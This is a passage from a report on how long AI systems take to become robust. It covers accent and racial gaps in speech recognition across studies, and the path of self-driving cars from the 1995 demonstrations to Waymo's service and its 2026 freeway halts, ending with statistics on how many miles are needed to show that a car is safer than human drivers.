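Each of these studies describes systems at a single point in time. In *Connecting the Dots* (October 2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues asked whether the accent gap has shrunk as systems have improved. They tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 by Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. They used eight datasets from four collections of accented English, none of which the developers had used in their own evaluations. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language.

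For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues picked the accent with the highest average error rate over the whole period. They measured the gap as the error rate for that accent minus the rate for a standard accent, which was mainstream American English in seven datasets and southern British English in the eighth. A system with error rates of 25% for Vietnamese-accented English and 5% for American English would have a gap of 20 points.

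The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English against American English in readings from *The Little Prince*. The gap declined significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. One was L2-Arctic, a set of sentences read by second-language speakers, where even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. The other was the British and Irish dataset, but the gap there widened again with each of the latest releases, returning to the 9-point average with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual.

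The group also measured setbacks, cases where a newer system did worse than an older one. If four successive systems have error rates of 10%, 8%, 15% and 9%, three pairs show a setback: 10% to 15%, 8% to 15% and 8% to 9%. The average setback is (5 + 7 + 1)/3, or 4.3 percentage points.

| Dataset | Accent with the highest error | Its average setback | Standard accent's average setback |
|---|---|---|---|
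| L2-Arctic, read aloud | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish speakers | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |

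The minority accent had the larger average setback every time, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish dataset. The worst case was a 65-point rise in the error rate for Nkore speakers between a Whisper model from December 2022 and Meta's MMS from May 2023. Top-ranked systems also had setbacks. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen has an average error rate of about 5% on a popular leaderboard, but it transcribed one Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", although an older Whisper model had got the phrase right.

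Metzger and colleagues blame the developers' choice of tests. Only 12 of the 61 English evaluations in the developers' reports used a dataset chosen for its variety of accents. A developer who tests mostly on American English will notice if a new model gets worse at it, but could easily miss the same decline in Nkore-accented English.

### How far the sixteen systems can be compared

The 16 systems are not successive versions of one product. MMS covers more than 1,000 languages and Omnilingual more than 1,600, and their developers accepted lower accuracy in English in exchange. Four of the other systems are a university's attempts to reproduce Whisper with public data. Anyone who had Whisper in 2022 could keep using it after MMS came out, so the 65-point setback did not make speech recognition worse for Nkore speakers in general. The best result available at each date is more useful for dating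 a lag, and it can only improve. The ten-point gap on L2-Arctic is such a result, so it is stronger evidence of a lasting problem than the setbacks are.

A moderate decline in the gap could also have gone undetected, because with 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant. Two datasets met that threshold, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.60, but the gap might have been shrinking in the other six as well.

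Choosing the worst accent makes the gap larger. The last four datasets in the table come from a collection of 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five for each. One or two speakers who mumbled may partly explain why an accent had the highest error rate out of more than twenty. High error rates also leave more room for large setbacks. But the group ranked every accent by its average setback, and American English was among the three lowest in all seven datasets that included it. This result doesn't depend on which minority accent the researchers picked. The spontaneous L2-Arctic speech deserves little weight, because the only American speaker was one of the researchers, who made a single recording.

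None of these studies measured how well people understand the same recordings. People may also find some unfamiliar accents harder than others, so a gap of zero may be a stricter standard than they would meet.

### What reduced the errors

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, more than 300 times as much as IBM used in 2017. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported an error rate of 19.6% on the full collection of Black speakers' interviews, almost exactly the rate for white speakers in the 2020 study. Google then used even more audio for its Universal Speech Model, which it first trained on 12 million hours of untranscribed YouTube recordings. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites an error rate of 11.2% for that model on the same collection.

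Training on more audio can reduce errors for all speakers but reduce them more for some groups than others. Chang and colleagues tested four models that had first learned from large amounts of untranscribed speech and a fifth that had not. They trained all five to transcribe using 100 hours of audiobooks. The four models with the extra training had an average error rate of 44.3% for Black speakers, compared with 74.8% for the fifth model. For white speakers, the rates were 31.8% and 65.3%. The improvement was similar in percentage points, but errors fell by 41% for Black speakers and 51% for white speakers, so the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to white speakers' rose from 1.15 to 1.39. Recording quality again complicates the comparison, because the white speakers were recorded in a soundproofed booth.

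Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, can improve speech recognition for a particular group. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a classifier to find African American English in a large pool of audio, then fine-tuned a speech recognition program on what it found. The error rate for African American English fell by 7.7%, and the gap with mainstream American English shrank by 38.9%. Both figures are relative, and the gap was already small, so a modest improvement removed much of it. For example, the figures would fit a program whose error rate for African American English fell from 10% to 9.2% while its rate for mainstream English stayed at 8%.

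Programs fine-tuned on speech from one source may not do well on speech from another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on part of the interview collection, and its average error rate on the rest fell from 34% to 27%. On the Princeville documentary, however, the fine-tuned version's error rate was 82%, nearly three times the original Whisper's. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a program on Black speech to transcribe tutors' lessons, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Their results also show how transcription errors can distort decisions about people. When other software rated the tutors' teaching from human transcripts, the Black tutors scored higher than the white tutors, but this advantage was no longer evident when it used machine transcripts.

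How much data would it take to close a gap? The best available estimate is for Jamaican Patois, a creole that draws most of its vocabulary from English. Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, describe work by Madden and colleagues, who collected 42.58 hours of it. A large Whisper model had an error rate of 89% on Patois before fine-tuning, and a medium-sized one reached 30% after it. Madden and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula, where *M* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training data:

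word error rate (%) = 158.06 × M^−0.255 × D^−0.269

Halving the error rate requires about 13 times as much data (2^(1/0.269)) with the same model, or a model about 15 times as large with the same data. If both increase together, each must be a little under four times as large.

Galbraith and colleagues give less than 5% as a typical error rate for standard English. By the formula, cutting the error rate from 30% to 5% would take about 780 times the data, or roughly 33,000 hours if the 30% result used the whole collection. This estimate extends the formula far beyond the data behind it, so it is only a guide to the scale of the task. That many hours would be about a twentieth of Whisper's training data, but nobody has transcribed anything like that much Patois. Varieties of speech that seldom appear online gain least from wider data collection, as do rare objects in image recognition.

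### Systems with language models inside

Many of the newest speech recognition systems convert audio into numbers and pass them to a large language model already trained on text, which writes the transcript. Since most of that text is standard written English, the model might "correct" other varieties towards the standard.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared five speech recognition systems that use large language models with three Whisper models and an older system without a language model. It found no sign that language models widen racial gaps. Among the accurate systems, IBM's Granite-8B, which uses a language model, had the smallest gap on Fair-Speech, with an error rate 2.28 times as high for the worst-served ethnic group as for the best-served. For the three Whisper models, the ratio was between 3.13 and 4.04. Black speakers had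 the highest error rate in all nine systems.

The most accurate system, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Its error rate for Black speakers was the lowest of the nine systems, although its relative gap between the two groups was the largest.

| | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five services, interviews (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) | 35% | 19% | 16 | 1.8 |
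| Four services, word lists (Scott and colleagues, tested 2022) | 20% | 15% | 5 | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3, read prompts | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, read prompts | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The recordings differ between the first three rows, so only the last two are directly comparable. Whisper large-v3 had almost no gap between Black and white speakers, but mainly because it did badly for both. Its error rate was lowest for Asian speakers, at about a third of its rate for Black speakers.

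Newer or larger models can also fail in new ways on particular accents. Whisper's error rate for Indian-accented speech was 17.6% with the small model, 13.2% with the medium one and 19.0% with the large one. The large model often added words nobody had said, sometimes repeating a phrase over and over. The systems with language models did this much less. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates between 4.4% and 8.0% for all six accent groups in clean recordings. When the testers added moderate noise, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents.

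Other studies of speech-enabled language models found that accent had only small effects. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent tested with two models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni. The speech was synthetic, which probably made it clearer and more uniform than real accented speech. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), nine models answered spoken multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean. Changing the speaker's accent had a small but consistent effect on the models' confidence, and changing the order of the answers had a larger effect.

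The version of a model on a phone may also be less accurate than the version researchers test, because developers shrink models so that they need less computing power. When Ginjala and colleagues removed half the connections in Whisper large-v3, its error rate on Fair-Speech rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers, which more than doubled the gap between them. If each error takes five seconds to fix, Black speakers would spend 30 seconds more than Asian speakers correcting each minute of speech with the original model, and 64 seconds more with the compressed one. Another form of compression, training a small model to imitate a large one, narrowed the gaps between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons.

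### Accents in a banking assistant

People who talk to a voice assistant want the right answer more than a perfect transcript. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) studied both for the British bank NatWest in *Mind the Accent Gap*. Ninety people read out requests, such as how much they had spent at a shop last year. The researchers added simulated noise, echo and poor phone lines to the recordings, transcribed them with 11 system set-ups, and asked a language model to turn each transcript into a database query.

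In nine of the 11 set-ups, the error rate for Scottish speakers was the same as or lower than for speakers from southern England, despite the reputation of Scottish accents for being hard for voice assistants to recognise. The group that combined Northern Irish, Welsh, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands accents did a little worse in most set-ups. With only 20 to 26 speakers in each group, differences of a percentage point or two could easily be due to the individuals who took part. Recording conditions mattered much more than accent. The average error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings and 28.6% under the hardest simulated conditions.

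Testing a speech recognition model only on whole recordings can miss a gap between accents that appears when the audio arrives in short pieces, as it might for a live assistant. With whole recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 11.4% for Scottish speakers and 11.8% for southern English speakers. When it received the audio in one-second pieces, the rates rose to 22.2% and 12.9%.

Fine-tuning a smaller system that can transcribe live on British financial requests cut its average error rate from 18.2% to 16.1% and narrowed the gap between its best- and worst-served accents from 2.3 to 1.5 points. Across the systems, a lower word error rate usually meant more correct queries, but which words were wrong also mattered. Some systems transcribed "sixty" days as "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant then confidently answered the wrong question.

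### Two lags

Black speakers waited between three and four years for the accuracy that white speakers already had. In the 2020 study, which Koenecke and colleagues submitted in October 2019, the average error rate for white speakers was 19%. Whisper just missed this for Black speakers in September 2022, with 19.6%, and Google's model beat it in 2023, with 11.2%. Google's result was also better than the 15% that white speakers got from the best service in 2020, so comparing against the best service instead of the average makes little difference to the lag. However, the start date is for products on sale, while the end date is for a research model.

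Fair-Speech, which uses the same sentences for everyone, gives a second estimate of the lag. Whisper large-v3, released in November 2023, had an error rate of 9.4% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had reached 8.5% for Black speakers by early 2026, just over two years later. The true lag is probably longer, because Whisper's error rate for white speakers was unusually high.

The gap has not yet closed, so the full length of the lag is unknown. It had lasted nine and a half years from Microsoft's claim in October 2016 to April 2026, when Ginjala and colleagues published their comparison, in which the most accurate system had a 5.7-point gap between Black and white speakers. Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, had statistically indistinguishable error rates for the two groups, but this does not count as the end of the lag because the gap reappeared in more accurate systems. Metzger and colleagues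 also found large gaps for second-language accents in the systems they tested up to November 2025.

In percentage points, the gap in error rates was about a third as large in the best 2026 system as in the average service of 2020, but as a ratio it had grown from 1.8 to 3.0. Someone dictating a letter cares mostly about their own error rate, which has fallen a great deal. The ratio matters more when people compete on the basis of machine transcripts, as in automated job interviews.

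The ratio also determines how many years speech recognition for one group lags behind that for another. The best error rate for Black speakers fell from 27% (Microsoft, 2020) to 11.2% (Google, 2023), halving about every 2.4 years. At that pace, a ratio of 1.8 means that error rates for Black speakers are about two years behind those for white speakers, and a ratio of 3.0 means they are nearly four years behind. If the newer ratio is typical, the delay has grown even though the gap in percentage points has shrunk.

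## Self-driving cars from first demonstration to public service

Self-driving cars are the clearest case in which robustness means very rare failure. A speech recognition program can get one word in twenty wrong and still be worth using, but a car with nobody at the wheel has to finish nearly every trip without a serious mistake. Driving also has no standard test comparable to ImageNet or Switchboard. Its headline milestones are demonstrations, and in each one the car had help, such as a person on the pedals, a closed road or a map.

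### From Pittsburgh to Phoenix

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A program used camera images to detect features running parallel to the road, such as lane markings, tyre tracks and oil stains, and worked out from them which way the road was bending. Pomerleau and Jochem steered for the remaining 52 miles or so and worked the accelerator and brake throughout, so the computer never had to decide when to stop. They showed that a computer could keep a car in its lane for hours, mostly on freeways. In the same year Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove to Denmark and back in a Mercedes whose computer also controlled the speed, with a person taking over for about 5% of the distance.

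DARPA, the US military's research agency, then held contests for vehicles with nobody aboard. In the first, in March 2004, no vehicle got more than eight miles along a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a long list of coordinates to follow, and the vehicles did not have to deal with traffic.

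DARPA held its November 2007 contest on the streets of a disused air base in California. The vehicles had to obey traffic law, wait their turn at junctions, park, and merge with cars driven by professionals. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. The roads had no pedestrians or working traffic lights, and DARPA gave the teams a digital map of them.

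Google hired leading members of both winning teams and began its own project in 2009. Its founders chose ten 100-mile routes on public roads in California, and a car had to drive each one without the person at the wheel taking over. The team finished all ten by autumn 2010. The cars coped with real city traffic, but the engineers chose when to drive and could repeat a route after a failure.

On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. The car's top speed was 25 miles per hour, and Google had tested it thoroughly in the same neighbourhood. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2018 California first let Waymo test without a driver, but only in parts of five towns near Google's headquarters, Automotive Fleet reported. Waymo started charging for rides around Phoenix that December,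 usually with a specialist at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

| Start | To the first ride alone (October 2015) | To public service in Phoenix (October 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1995, steering across the United States | 20 years | 25 years |
| October 2005, desert contest | 10 years | 15 years |
| November 2007, contest with traffic | 8 years | 13 years |
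| Autumn 2010, Google's ten routes | 5 years | 10 years |

Mahan's ride is a poor endpoint because it was a single trip on a day Google chose. The Phoenix service is a better one because it has run for six years, well beyond the two-year test of durability suggested earlier. The 1995 trip is a poor starting point for comparison with Phoenix because lane-keeping on a freeway is a small part of driving in a city. The 2007 contest and Google's routes both involved junctions and other cars, so the best estimate for city streets is 10 to 13 years, with the lower figure measured from Google's routes, the harder demonstration.

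### The operating domain

No company offers a driverless car that can go everywhere a person could drive. Each service has an operating domain, the set of places, roads, weather and speeds in which the system is allowed to drive.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain in which a company may deploy self-driving cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may carry paying passengers there. Before applying to deploy its cars, a company must test them for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then at least 50,000 miles without one, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV approved a much larger domain for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the commission.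 The commission's approval took effect nearly nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Any lag measured to the start of public service therefore includes time spent getting permission.

A driverless car's operating domain can also shrink at short notice. Sierra Daily News describes new California rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and cars already inside have to leave.

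Waymo's record gives a different date for each domain:

| Domain | Open to anyone, with nobody at the wheel | Time since the 2007 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the Phoenix area | October 2020 | 13 years |
| San Francisco streets | June 2024 | 17 years |
| Los Angeles streets | November 2024 | 17 years |
| Freeways | November 2025, then halted twice | over 19 years, still open |

The lag ended in Phoenix in 2020, but public driverless taxi service did not reach San Francisco until more than three years later. Other cities then followed much faster than the first. In November 2025, Waymo was offering driverless rides in five cities, according to CBS News. A year later, CNN counted 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), while Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series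 Of Incidents*.

The driving software carries over from one city to the next, but some of the work has to be repeated. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo began preparing for its first German city by mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how the cars keep encountering situations in new cities that they are not prepared to handle.

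Separate dates for each domain let a city council distinguish a service that has run for six years from one that doesn't exist. A single threshold, under which computers master driving only when they can do it wherever people do, is a fair reading of the word "driving", but it would lose that distinction. The lag would still be open everywhere, and the Phoenix date would mean little. Freeways provide a better test of whether domains are really separate, because the same cars and software have succeeded on streets and failed on freeways at the same time.

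### Freeways

Freeways turned out to be the hard part for self-driving cars, according to the journalist Andrew Hawkins, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). The industry had long expected them to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic. The 1995 minivan also did most of its steering on freeways.

Waymo became the first company in the United States to offer the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. It had already been driving autonomously on freeways for years. Waymo offered the rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later in Miami and Austin.

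Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and that five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at identifying closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of the zone. Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May.

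In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars by sending new software to its own fleet. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed cars that might be in one. Waymo told the agency that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but only on 30 July did it announce the return of freeway rides for passengers, starting in Phoenix (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

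Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo released another update that day to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars drove into a lane closed with cones on 9 November.

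On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*), much as Google did in 2010.

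Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars, before it had finished a remedy. When Rivers wrote about the recall on 30 November, the interim fix was still to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline.

Public freeway service therefore lasted about six months the first time and under four months the second. Neither period comes close to two years, so the freeway lag has not ended. It has lasted more than 31 years if counted from the 1995 trip, or one year if counted from November 2025, when paying passengers first took it as settled that the cars could drive on freeways.

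### How rare were the freeway failures?

The failure rate was low by the standards of any AI benchmark. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, or roughly 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November. Its cars entered closed lanes 11 times in that period, about once per 260,000 rides. Most rides don't use a freeway, and Waymo has not published the share that do. If one in ten did, the rate would be about one entry per 26,000 freeway rides, or between four and five nines of reliability. These figures are rough because some of the cars may have been empty.

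Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a rare failure can do. Waymo points out that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV was concerned that construction workers were present. At 65 miles per hour a car needs nearly seven times the braking distance it needs at 25. When it can't determine how to proceed, it can often stop safely in its lane on a city street, but not at highway speed. Waymo itself made a similar judgement to the regulator's when it stopped the rides in May and halted them in November in states where the Californian order did not apply.

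The failures also came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so when one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to misread it too. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. A failure rate of one in 26,000, averaged over millions of rides, hides the risk to a road crew, which may face several failing cars in one night.

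The Go program KataGo also failed again after a fix, when retraining stopped one attack but left it open to variants. Nobody was attacking Waymo's cars, but construction crews lay out cones in so many ways that software that handles the closures in its training data may not handle the next one.

### Did the lag on city streets really end?

While Waymo was failing on freeways, its service on ordinary streets kept growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported an expansion about two weeks before the DMV's order, which did not restrict street service. The first freeway halt did reduce Waymo's ridership. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) estimates that its cars gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, 13% below April's peak. After freeway service resumed, weekly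 rides reached a record of about 357,000 in September.

The street service also has unsolved problems. Federal investigators are investigating why Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses that have their red lights flashing. Waymo released a fix in late 2025, but most of the violations happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The second recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car obeyed the officer at first, then lost sight of them. Waymo had also recalled about 3,800 cars in May after one drove into floodwater.

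Self-driving cars have met one threshold for robust performance on public streets, a public service that runs for two years with nobody at the wheel, so by that measure the lag has ended. They have not yet met a stricter threshold, which also requires them to handle school buses, floods and police officers as reliably as a competent driver does. A third threshold is safety relative to human drivers, which has to be judged with separate statistics. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

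### What shortened the lag

The fullest account of what made driverless service possible comes from the company that runs the largest one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits several choices of design:

- Three kinds of sensor cover for each other. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the exact shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.
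- A detailed map, made in advance, tells the car what to expect, so its computer can concentrate on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.
- A few large learned models have replaced many small ones that each did one job, such as spotting pedestrians. Developers use the large models to train smaller ones that fit on the car's computer.
- A separate system checks every path the main system proposes against the laws of physics and the traffic code, and can block it.
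- In simulation, the other vehicles react to what Waymo's car does. Replaying a recording is less useful, because a recorded driver won't brake when the simulated car swerves.
- A program that Waymo calls the Critic searches the millions of miles driven each week, and tens of billions in simulation, for bad driving that engineers should look at.

These choices are plausible, but the list is a company's defence of its own design and doesn't measure how much each one helped. The dates are some evidence of which ones mattered. The leading cars of 2007 already had lidar, radar and a map of the course, so those alone could not have been enough to launch a service. Large learned models came later. AlexNet's success in 2012 persuaded the field that neural networks could recognise objects, which Google's cars had to do to tell a cyclist from a signpost. Much of the ten years between Google's routes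 and Phoenix probably went into learned perception and finding rare situations to train and test on.

Maps and limited domains also shortened the lag, by making the task smaller. A company that picks wide, sunny streets and maps every kerb can open a service years before its software could cope with an unmapped mountain road. It must then map and test each new place before expanding there. The lag to the first opening is therefore much shorter than the lag to general availability, even for the same technology.

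Simulation is limited because engineers have to think of a situation, or find it on the road, before they can simulate it well. Waymo presumably tested its June fix in simulation, but its cars were driving into closed lanes again by October. Hand signals are another example. In August 2026 Waymo described how models that combine vision and language help its cars understand an officer directing traffic after a collision. Three months later it filed the recall over officers at junctions.

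### Remote staff

When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it can send a request to a person in an office. That person views the car's camera feeds and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path. Waymo counts these miles as fully autonomous because, it says, the car stays in control of the driving and can reject the suggestion.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, disagrees. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua. He considers the cars highly automated but dependent on people the passengers never see, and thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about this.

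Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, but two quarters are too few to tell whether it is falling over the long term, and Waymo was expanding into new areas at the time.

Remote help may require little labour. If each stop took three minutes of staff time, an average of four people on duty around the clock could have handled every stop for a fleet that drove 33.3 million miles. A taxi company would need thousands of drivers to cover that distance. The timing of the work matters more than the amount, because a safety driver has to react within about a second, while a car that has stopped and requested help can usually wait. Remote staff therefore don't prevent most crashes, and the car has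 to be dependable enough to detect when it needs help.

A Waymo car does not always detect when it needs help. The cars that drove between cones at speed in May did not stop to request it. As part of its remedy, Waymo made more remote assistance available once a car has entered a construction zone, using more human help to address a gap in the software.

Remote help also runs short when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived together that they piled up, and cars blocked the streets. Cars that need help every 206 miles on average may all need it in the same ten minutes, for the same reason that three cars drive into one closure.

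Reimer is right about the word, and the company is right that something important changed in Phoenix in 2020. If the lag ends once nobody in the car has to be able to drive, it can end even while the cars get remote help. If it ends only when the system works without any people behind it, it hasn't ended in any city, and the flat rate of stops gives no sign of an end. The first definition is more useful for passengers and for estimating what happens to taxi drivers' jobs. The second matters to anyone using driverless cars as evidence about AI systems that will have no person to ask for help.

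### Cruise and Tesla

The end dates given so far all come from one company. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seemed close behind it. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022 and began charging for them that June. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

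Cruise's public service lasted 20 months, so it would have failed the two-year test. An observer who counted openings in the spring of 2022 would have wrongly included Cruise as one of two companies whose lag had ended.

Unlike Waymo, Tesla relies mainly on cameras, without lidar or the kind of detailed map Waymo uses. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene, and employees were still on board when Waymo opened its freeway service that November. In January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car. Those rides weaken Waymo's claim that several kinds of sensor are indispensable, at least for a small service in one city. They don't yet refute it, because rare failures take many miles to show up and Tesla's service can't reach two years without staff on board before January 2028.

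Judging by California's permits, most of the field is still far from public service. A paper by the California Assembly, with mileage figures up to November 2025, counts 36 companies with permission to test with a driver, down from a high of 58. Six had received a permit to test without a driver, and three had received a permit to deploy driverless cars. The paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

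In China, Baidu began charging for rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and it was still doing so two years later. This second lasting service began almost 15 years after the 2007 contest, compared with 13 for the first. A second American robotaxi company could reach two years of service in September 2027 at the earliest, nearly 20 years after the contest, if Amazon's Zoox keeps running the service it opened in Las Vegas in September 2025.

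## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safer than a driver

A driverless car can be safer than human drivers for years before anybody can show it. Serious crashes are so rare that a small fleet would probably go a long time without one, even if it drove badly. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in October 2020, but gathering good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do took three more years. Nobody can yet tell from its published crash figures whether the cars also kill fewer people.

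### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash. Its true rate of fatal crashes could still be well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the chance of a fatal crash is *F* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*) when *F* is tiny. The 95% upper limit is the value of *F* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

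e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so F = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If self-driving cars cover 3 million miles without an injury crash, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on their injury crash rate at about one per million miles, with 95% confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a fleet of self-driving cars must drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

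Showing that a car is better than people usually takes far more driving, because random counts fluctuate by roughly their square root. Suppose a car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 500 million miles, people would cause about 5.5 deaths and the car 4.4, and nobody could tell that difference from luck. Over 11 billion miles the expected numbers are 124 and 99, and the gap of 25 is two and a half times the typical fluctuation. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is:

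n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the car's. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, a small improvement takes a very large number of miles to demonstrate. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. If a car's death rate were 80% lower than that of human drivers, there would be an 87% chance of showing that it is safer within about 580 million miles. This figure comes from exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a handful of deaths.

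Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's experience supports this, since the company gathered most of its driverless miles by running a taxi service. Its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

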